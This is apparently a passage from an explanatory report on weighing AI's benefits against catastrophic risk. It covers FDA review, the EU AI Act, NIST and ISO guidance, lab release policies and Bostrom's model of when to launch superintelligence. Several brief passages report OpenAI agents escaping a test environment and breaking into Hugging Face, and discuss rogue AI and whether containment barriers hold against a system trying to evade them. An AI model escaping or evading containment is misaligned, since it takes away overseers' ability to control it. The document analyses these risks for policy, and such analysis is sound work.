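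The FDA could accept that radiology software does a lot of good and still refuse the petition, because the petition was about the marginal effect of one check, 510(k) review. That review doesn't seem to have cut off the supply of new devices, since the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through it in 2025. That number doesn't show how many patients waited for the devices, which also has to be weighed.

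The FDA's approach is a poor model for catastrophic risk. Its reviewers generally count only risks and benefits supported by valid scientific evidence and leave out theoretical ones. This is sensible for a hip implant, because otherwise anyone could block a device by raising a hypothetical harm. Applied to a frontier model, the same rule would treat the risk of an unprecedented accident as zero until one had happened. The reviewers also consider each device only for its intended use and target patients. If someone used the same software to rob a bank, the assessment would not cover the harm to the bank's customers.

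The method is hard to apply to general-purpose models, even in medicine. Mesko reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, open for comment until 19 October, on how to assess such devices, including agents and devices built on *foundation models*, general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs. Reviewers could probably assess a chatbot that advises diabetics on insulin, because its job and patients are clear, but not the general-purpose model it is built on.

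### When protecting people makes a system high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on AI systems it classes as *high-risk*. A system can fall into that class because its job is to protect people. This makes sense because people stop taking other precautions once they rely on a machine to protect them. A gas company with an automatic leak detector may send out fewer inspectors, so a detector that fails without anyone noticing can be worse than none.

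The legal term is *safety component*. EU lawmakers rewrote the definition in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July. A part of a product or of an AI system now counts as a safety component if it passes either of two tests:

- its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property;
- its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

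The leak detector meets both tests. Software that steers a factory robot may meet only the test about failure, because its purpose is to move boxes.

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. One applies when the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and the product must pass an outside assessment before sale. Software that reads mammograms would normally qualify as a medical device itself, so the Act would treat it as high-risk even if trials showed that it saves lives.

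The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's examples include systems that monitor water pressure. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. An AI tool that only looks for intruders on a water company's network would therefore not be high-risk under this entry, although a failure could let an attacker in. The exclusion makes defensive tools easier to adopt, but it fits badly with the reasoning behind the rest of the entry.

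A "high-risk" system is not necessarily bad or banned, but its provider must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. None of these duties lets a provider offset a dangerous fault against lives saved elsewhere. Officials consider benefits earlier, when they draw up the categories. Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider a system's likely benefits, including improvements in product safety, before it adds a use to the high-risk list.

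The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. The European Union's stated reason was that the old definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI that companies use solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. Another paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten queues is excluded unless a fault in it could close the doors on a passenger.

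The failure test matters because the provider decides what a system is for, so a company that wants to avoid the high-risk duties has a reason to describe a protective feature as an efficiency feature. How well the test prevents this will depend on how strictly regulators apply it. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has issued only draft guidelines on classification.

The duties themselves are still some way off. The European Parliament gives two new dates:

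| Type of high-risk system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Water pressure monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in products under EU product law | Software controlling a lift's doors | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, but lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Oddly, the new timetable applies the exclusion for convenience software only from August 2028, eight months after the duties for infrastructure begin, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

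The strength of the European approach is that good average results don't excuse a specific danger. American regulators made a similar choice when they investigated Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses, even though the company's injury figures were excellent. The weakness is that the duties apply to the AI system and not to whatever it replaces. Suppose a town has ten burst gas pipes a year, and AI monitoring would prevent eight of them while causing one new accident. If the gas company keeps using manual inspections because of the paperwork, the town has ten accidents a year instead of three.

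Lawmakers have tried to limit paperwork by avoiding duplicate requirements. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. Most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to cars and some other vehicles, and lawmakers expect vehicle law to deal with the risk. General-purpose models have separate duties in their own chapter, so a developer can't use the good record of medical software to satisfy the rules for a frontier model.

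### Separate jobs for a security team

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the two questions in cybersecurity. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that many organisations use to plan their defences. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a version for AI, the Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence. The draft divides the work into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

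A hospital might use an AI tool to defend its network against intruders. The tool also needs securing, because an attacker who tampers with it could make it ignore his activity. Meanwhile, the hospital's staff will get more convincing fake emails because criminals use AI to write them, and the monitoring tool may not help with those at all. A manager who asked only whether AI made the hospital more secure could easily forget one of these three jobs, so it helps to keep a separate list for each.

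The division is practical and probably the best available for an organisation planning its own work. It isn't designed to settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It also reflects the organisation's point of view, so it is a weak guide for a developer whose model might harm people who have never been its customers.

### A fence round the robot

Engineers who design industrial machinery separate the questions more exactly. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its job, such as a sensor that stops a saw when a hand comes near. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI from two international standards bodies. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function and AI whose dangers are contained by conventional safeguards, and it also covers using AI to design safety functions.

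If AI steers a warehouse robot and a light beam cuts the power whenever a person steps inside the robot's area, engineers have to prove that the beam and the switch work, not that the AI is safe. They have known how to do this for decades. If the warehouse replaces the beam with an AI camera that recognises people, the camera's AI becomes the safeguard, and someone has to show that it almost never misses a person. This reliability is much harder to show for a system that learned from examples than for a switch.

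AI outside the safety function can still affect safety. If the safeguard fails independently each time it is needed, the expected number of accidents is

accidents per year = times the safeguard is needed per year × chance that it fails when needed

Suppose the robot would hit somebody ten times a year without the beam, and the beam fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. An accident will then happen about once in 100 years. If a new version of the AI drives more aggressively and the beam is needed 100 times a year, an accident will happen about once in ten years, even though the beam itself has not changed. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore separates AI that can indirectly affect a safety function from AI that designers have isolated well enough to have no effect on it.

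Engineers can use an unreliable AI system without trusting it completely if a simple, reliable barrier stops its mistakes from hurting anyone. Frontier models are a harder case because the barrier may not be independent of the system it contains. A warehouse robot doesn't try to turn off its safety beam, but OpenAI's agents did break out of their test environment. For such systems, engineers have to test whether the barrier holds when the system tries to get past it.

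### Frontier models: a report and two sets of release rules

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, covers general-purpose AI and focuses on risks that emerge at the frontier of its abilities. It mostly leaves out narrow systems, such as systems that read mammograms. The report acknowledges that general-purpose AI already brings benefits in areas such as healthcare, research and education, and argues that people need to manage the risks to get the full benefit. It doesn't try to calculate the net effect of the benefits and harms, and it makes no policy recommendations.

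That is a reasonable division of labour, but a minister who read only this report would learn little about the benefits a restriction would prevent. The minister would need a second, equally careful report on those benefits before deciding.

AI companies also have written rules for severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous ability must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm before release. The rule has no step at which a large enough medical benefit would make up for weak safeguards, which protects the release decision from commercial pressure. Its weakness is that deciding what "sufficiently" means requires a judgement about how much risk is worth taking, which is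 hard to make without thinking about benefits.

Benefits can still affect how a company releases a model. Whatever OpenAI's reasoning, its limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities preserve many of the model's benefits and provide some protection, without requiring anyone to weigh benefits such as cancer research against harms such as bank robbery.

Both companies' rules also make allowances for competition. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under that version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

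A company can make a sound argument that pausing prevents little harm if another company releases an equally dangerous model the next day. This argument uses what other companies would do anyway as the baseline. But if two companies each treat the other as the baseline, both can relax their rules while correctly claiming that their own restraint would have made little difference. Neither has to show that the benefits of going ahead outweigh the risks they create together. An outside regulator could ask that question about both companies at once.

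### What the state committees wrote

Politicians often have to consider AI's benefits and risks before they have a particular product or rule to assess. In the United States, 31 states have set up committees to study AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the reports that 18 of these had published between 2020 and 2025.

For each of nine areas, such as health or education, the researchers gave each report separate scores for benefits and risks: 0 points if it left them out, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them properly. With 18 reports, the maximum for benefits or risks in one area is 36 points. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. These totals measure depth of discussion, so they don't show how many reports mentioned benefits or risks. In agriculture, no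 report mentioned any risks.

The committees did lean towards benefits, but the scores probably exaggerate this. The committees often described risks such as bias and misinformation in general terms, without tying them to an area such as health or farming, so the scores for those areas leave these passages out. Their instructions also favoured benefits. Eleven of the 18 wanted to help their state's economy, and ten wanted to improve government services with AI. But 15 gave responsible governance as a reason for their work, so most of them can't fairly be accused of ignoring risk.

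The choice of risks is more worrying than the total. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the reports with 65 documents in a catalogue of research on AI risks. AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones was discussed in 48 percent of the documents but by none of the 18 committees. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57 percent of the documents but only about three of the reports. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the catalogue's documents were chosen for classifying risks, and the committees finished before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The committees did better on one subject, with half of them discussing AI that works worse for some groups than others, compared with 17 percent of the documents.

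The mix of witnesses may explain some of this. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. People who sell a product tend to know its uses well, and they have less reason to discuss how it might hurt someone who never bought it.

The committees covered benefits and risks in the same reports but didn't weigh them against each other. Most called for a balance between the two, but many of their recommendations were for more study, more data or another committee. New Jersey did take a position on timing, warning the state against waiting until people understood generative AI better because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". That may be right for a chatbot that answers questions about driving licences, but to support it, the committee would have needed to estimate what the state would lose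 by waiting six months and what it might learn in that time.

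## Weighing lives saved by AI against the risk of catastrophe

A committee deciding whether to wait has to compare the harm that happens during the wait with the harm that waiting prevents. The comparison is hardest when the benefit depends on the dangerous system itself, as a tenfold increase in medical discoveries might. In that case, premise (3), that precaution means giving up the benefit, is true, and the argument depends on premise (4), that the loss is bigger than the harm precaution prevents.

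### Four kinds of trade-off

A measure that reduces one risk often raises another. *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener about health and environmental policy, calls the first the *target risk* and the second the *countervailing risk*. It sorts the cases by whether the two harms are of the same type and whether they fall on the same people.

| Trade-off | Type of harm | People affected | An AI example |
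|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | Driverless cars prevent some crashes on a city's roads and cause others |
| Substitution | Different | Same | AI screening catches tumours early but sends some of the women screened for operations they didn't need |
| Transfer | Same | Different | Large companies fix their software with AI, so criminals break into a small hospital instead |
| Transformation | Different | Different | A model helps chemists find a cancer drug, and somebody else uses it to spread a disease |

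To assess an offset, an analyst mostly has to count. A substitution also requires judging how many unnecessary operations one early diagnosis is worth, but a patient can make that judgement for herself. A transfer raises the question of why the hospital should be harmed to make the companies safer. A transformation raises both problems, and no single person can settle them by stating a preference.

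A catastrophe caused by a frontier model doesn't fit this scheme neatly. It would kill the cancer patients along with everybody else, so the people who stood to gain would bear some of the risk. But it would also kill people who had gained nothing, and destroy things that no cancer drug could replace. Much of the dispute about premise (4) is about whether this trade is an offset, in which lives saved are weighed against lives lost, or a transformation.

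### Driverless cars as the clean case

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared two policies for driverless cars. One allowed sales once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Kalra and Groves ran the comparison for hundreds of possible futures, because nobody knew how quickly people would buy the cars or how quickly the cars would improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

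As a simplified example, suppose that human drivers would kill 10,000 people a year on the trips that driverless cars could take over. Driverless cars that are 10 percent safer would save 1,000 of those people each year. If cars that are 90 percent safer will arrive in ten years either way, releasing the 10-percent-safer cars now would save 10,000 more people by then than waiting.

Waiting can save more lives only if early release delays the better car. Each year of delay would mean 8,000 more deaths, because the better car would save 9,000 lives a year and the early one only 1,000. A delay of 15 months would therefore cancel the gain from early release. Driverless cars released early would be involved in 9,000 deaths a year, and an angry public might ban them for much longer than 15 months. But more driving also gives engineers more experience, which could bring the better car sooner.

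This trade between risks is unusually simple because the deaths are of the same kind and happen on the same roads, although a sober driver who switches to a car only slightly better than the average driver may be worse off. A car that performs worse than expected also kills a limited number of people, and the regulator can count the deaths and order a recall, so early release is a way to learn. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could not be recalled, so the RAND result gives little reason to release a system early if it might escape.

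### A risky operation

The most serious attempt to apply the same arithmetic to superintelligence is Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which argues that people alive today should accept quite high risks to get the technology. Bostrom is an unexpected person to argue this, because his earlier work did a great deal to make human extinction by AI a respectable subject. He doesn't define superintelligence precisely, but he means AI that could greatly speed up medicine and most other science.

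Critics often compare building such AI to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to operating on a heart patient who will die without surgery but may die during it. The heart disease stands for ordinary causes of death, which kill 170,000 people a day, so doing nothing is not safe either.

His simplest model asks whether to launch now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom supposes that new medicine would keep everybody's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

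(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If success gave people 1,400 years, launching the AI would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe was below about 97 percent. If success gave them only 60 years, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

In general, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (years left without the launch / years left after a successful launch)

Under the formula, benefits that AI can deliver without the launch lower the highest acceptable risk. Suppose a successful launch would give people 80 years. From a baseline of 40 years, the highest acceptable risk is 50 percent. If narrow AI systems have already raised the baseline to 60, it is 25 percent. The good record of medical AI is therefore a reason to take fewer chances with frontier models, though people often cite it as a reason to hurry them. The effect nearly disappears if success would give people 1,400 years, because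 raising the baseline from 40 to 60 then lowers the limit only from 97 to 96 percent.

The 97 percent depends heavily on how much a very long life is worth. A few changes to the assumptions, made one at a time, give quite different limits:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 40 years without the launch, 1,400 with it | 97% |
| Each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before | 93% |
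| Catastrophe is as bad as 1,400 good years are good | 49% |
| People discount the future by 3 percent a year | 44% |
| Success gives only 60 years | 33% |

The second row uses a curve that Bostrom takes from health economics. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between death and twice as many years of life, but would accept one between death and a little over two and a half times as many. The row on catastrophe covers outcomes worse than death, which Bostrom's model leaves out, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. With discounting, 40 years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, because the distant centuries hardly count. Bostrom would add that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the discounted limit would rise to 72 percent.

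He also considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy, which would remove most of the benefit. He rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is a good reply to people who think the old have had enough, although it doesn't show that people want to live another thousand years.

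Even the lowest limit in the table is far above the risk people accept from other technologies, and well above many estimates of the danger from AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on steering and controlling future AI, puts the risk of extinction over the next decade above 10 percent. Neither figure is quite Bostrom's x, the risk of one launch on a given day, because the survey question included losing power without dying and both estimates presumably allow for precautions that people will take.

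On Bostrom's assumptions, the question of whether to build advanced AI now or never is fairly easy to answer, and people who find the answer absurd have to reject at least one of those assumptions. But people who ask for caution want to know whether building it a year later would be safer, and almost none of them want it never to be built.

### How long to wait

A patient who expects surgeons to get better can postpone the operation, at the risk of dying first. In a stripped-down version of Bostrom's timing model, a person alive today has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself. The chance of doing both is

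S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p·e^(−rt))

Here t is the wait in years, m is the yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, p is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. As the wait gets longer, the first factor shrinks because more people die before the launch, and the second grows because the technology gets safer.

Call the risk at any moment R. Waiting a little longer improves the odds at the rate r × R, because research removes a share r of the remaining risk each year. It also loses m × (1 − R), because people who would have survived the launch die first. Waiting pays as long as the improvement is larger than the loss, so the best moment to launch comes when they are equal:

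r × R = m × (1 − R), which gives R = m / (m + r)

Bostrom sets m, the annual death rate, at 2.5 percent, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. If r, the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls, is 20 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 11 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes about 7.5 years.

| Wait | Still alive at launch | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of surviving both |
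|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 7.5 years | 83% | 11% | 74% |
| 20 years | 61% | 1% | 60% |
| 50 years | 29% | Almost none | 29% |

Bostrom's own version also counts the years people live before the launch, and it measures safety progress as the percentage by which the risk falls each year. With the same starting risk and a fall of 20 percent a year, his formula gives a wait of 7.3 years. Applied to other starting points, it gives these waits:

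| Risk today | Falls 2% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 19.7 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

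The model recommends a short wait when safety research progresses quickly, because the work is soon done. It also recommends a short wait when progress is very slow, because waiting then removes too little risk. For example, if the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and falls by 2 percent of its current level each year, the first year of research removes one percentage point of risk, while ordinary deaths reduce people's chance of benefiting by slightly more. The model therefore recommends launching at once, despite the 50 percent risk. Such results are logically correct, but I doubt that any parliament would approve them.

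The 2.5 percent rate is also questionable. It gives the right life expectancy, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the wait in the stripped-down model rises from 7.5 years to about 13, and the risk at launch falls from 11 percent to below 4. The true wait is somewhat under 13 years, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

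### Hurrying first and pausing late

Safety progress probably won't be steady. Bostrom expects moderate progress until somebody has a system ready to launch, then a burst lasting weeks or months, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. After that he expects another year or so of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally very slow progress. He sums up the best approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists. In some, it is also best to speed up beforehand, to reach the productive period sooner.

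This is plausible, and it agrees with Amodei's view that pausing in 2023 would have taught researchers little. But it assumes that a finished superintelligence will stay contained while people inspect it. OpenAI's agents, which were far less capable, broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The plan also needs the developer to have time to spare once the system is built, and racing to build it is likely to use up that time.

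Bostrom's treatment of safety tests is easier to accept. He imagines a new system whose risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20 percent risk fails one test in five. One pass lowers the average estimate from 50 percent to about 20, and one failure raises it to about 80. Even this crude test separates terrible systems from tolerable ones, though it can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

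When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for what to do after each result instead of a fixed launch date. Under such a rule, the system is launched early if it keeps passing and held back if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's model, this always does better than deciding without tests, provided that whoever runs the launch will act on a failure.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom can compare developing superintelligence to operating on a patient because he counts only people who are already alive, and mostly counts their years of life. He can then weigh the years gained through medicine against the years lost in a catastrophe. He says he is examining one moral perspective and leaving others for later.

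If future generations matter, the main loss from waiting is the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity before the launch. The 2.5 percent of people who die each year no longer determine the result, because ordinary deaths don't end humanity. If the yearly chance of destruction is 0.1 percent, then by the same formula it is best to wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.5 percent, which takes 23 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile from this perspective.

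Most people's concern probably falls between these two views. Governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries but spend far more on living voters. A person who gives some weight to each view should want to wait longer than 7.5 years but could reasonably choose a wait well short of 23 years.

The second simplification is in a footnote, where Bostrom writes that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A 10 percent chance that everybody dies then counts the same as the certain death of one person in ten, or about 820 million people.

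For a person thinking only of herself, the certain death of 820 million people, a tenth of humanity, is much like a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, since her own chance of dying is 10 percent in both cases. The gamble is even fairer in one respect, because nobody survives at someone else's expense. But after the death of 820 million people there would still be children, languages, and survivors who could learn from what had happened. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would also end everything humanity might still have become.

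Part of the main argument against simply subtracting the risk of extinction from the lives that AI saves has nothing to do with future generations. Bets that look good one at a time can be ruinous when repeated. If each new model brought benefits that seemed to justify a 2 percent chance of extinction, 35 releases would leave humanity with about an even chance of survival. Bostrom's model assumes a single launch, which he admits is a simplification. Anyone who uses it to approve releases one at a time needs to track the cumulative risk.

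Another difficulty is that Bostrom uses a single rate of safety progress for risks that may not fall at the same rate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs that people can't control. A year of alignment research should help with rogue AIs, but it does little about a terrorist with a copy of last year's model. A pause could either calm a race or move it somewhere less visible. Bostrom partly accounts for this by allowing that weaker AI may make the world more dangerous during the wait. Doubling the yearly death rate in the simplified model shortens the best wait from 7.5 years to 4.6.

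### Life expectancy is not consent

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who has long admired Bostrom, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that one should count benefits as well as risks, but objects that Bostrom never mentions asking anyone for consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much to demand, since it would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

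Bostrom's own comparison to surgery supports Häggström's argument. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would add ten years to a patient's life may not perform it if the patient refuses. Developing advanced AI would be like operating on eight billion patients at once, many of whom don't believe they are ill.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom has described what people want. He predicts that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd. Nobody seems to have tested this in a proper survey, but his prediction is probably closer to the truth than an acceptable risk of 97 percent. He concedes that one could call such people confused about their own interests, but says he does not favour a paternalism that gives them long lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

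People's interests also differ in ways that an average hides. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. An 80-year-old with about eight years left has a yearly risk of dying of 12.5 percent, and in the simplified model she should want to launch after 16 months. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk is nearer 0.1 percent over the next few decades, should want to wait 23 years. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch sooner. A vote would at least show whether the 80-year-old agrees, since she may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom suggests that such concerns roughly cancel out because the young also love the old, but this is more a guess than a finding.

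A defender of the paper can reply that philosophers often work out what follows from a moral view without endorsing it, and that Bostrom explicitly denies supporting any particular policy. Häggström calls this disclaimer a form of deniability. He has a point, since a minister is more likely to remember the example of the heart patient than the disclaimer. But the disclaimer doesn't make the calculations wrong. Consent determines who may decide, and those people would still need to know how many people would die because of a year's delay.

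### The ethics of the people placing the bet

Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop the four categories of catastrophe, attacks a different moral view, total utilitarianism, in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise the sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. If AI systems could feel pleasure, and more of it per unit of electricity than humans, the theory would favour giving them the resources, even at humanity's expense. Hendrycks argues that people with utilitarian leanings hold influential posts at AI companies and might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy machines.

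Hendrycks cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, so it deserves little weight. Hendrycks allows that the people he names may not endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose.

Bostrom's timing paper gives no weight to future machines or future humans, so it is not an example of the reasoning that Hendrycks attacks. Counting only existing people often favours developing AI quickly, whereas total utilitarianism often favours a long delay because a catastrophe would destroy a huge future. Total utilitarians who think that AI would make an equally good future without people don't have this reason to delay.

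Hendrycks would replace utilitarianism with a theory he calls Eigenism, which says people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This fits how most parents feel about their children. It doesn't obviously settle when to launch a superintelligence, since a person can be close to both a dying mother and unborn grandchildren. A utilitarian can also reply that impartiality once required slave owners to free people they felt no connection to, and that the owners disliked that conclusion too.

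The more useful part of his complaint is that a few employees' moral theories shouldn't decide a question that affects everybody. This applies whether a company launches early because it counts only the welfare of people alive today or because it counts the welfare of machines. Any estimate of a superintelligence's net effect depends on whose welfare is counted, and whoever publishes the estimate should state that choice next to the result.

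### Whether a pause would end

All these waiting times assume that somebody can pause AI development and then restart it. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to countries with fewer scruples, or governments might exempt their armed forces and push the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could suddenly become much more capable when it ended, leaving no time to adjust.

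The danger most relevant to premise (4) is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water a minute from now. Even perfectly consistent people could delay indefinitely. If those with influence are never very old or very ill, they will always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them.

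In the stripped-down model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and the rates used before, waiting 7.5 years raises a person's chance of reaching the new era from 50 to 74 percent. A permanent pause would reduce that chance to zero, but waiting is still better if the chance of a permanent pause is below about 32 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is about three years and raises the chance only from 80 to 83 percent, so a 4 percent chance of a permanent pause would make waiting worse than not waiting. People who think the danger is moderate therefore have much more reason to fear clumsy pauses than people who think it is high.

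That calculation treats a permanent pause as equal to death. For somebody content with an ordinary lifespan, a pause would mean living another 40 years or so and then dying a normal death, with grandchildren who live on. A later generation could also reverse a pause, but not extinction.

Pauses do sometimes end. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most of that work resumed within about two years under containment rules. But they were a small community with similar interests, and they knew roughly what kind of rules would satisfy them. Nobody has an equally clear idea of what would show that a superintelligence was safe.

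Bostrom thinks the risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on who pauses. The risk is lowest when the leading developer uses its own lead to pause, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. It is highest under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, which would leave nowhere for the work to continue. But a pause by the leading developer would also be the shortest, since he estimates that the current leaders are a few months ahead. At the rate of progress used above, six months would reduce a 50 percent risk only to about 45 percent. A pause that short would help much only if safety research speeds up once the finished system exists.

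He also considers rules that permit a launch once the system meets set safety standards. Such rules could provide a way to end a pause, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough. If he is right, a government that wants a pause has to choose between one with a fixed end date, which may arrive before tests have shown whether the system is safe, and an open-ended one, which requires someone with the authority and willingness to end it.
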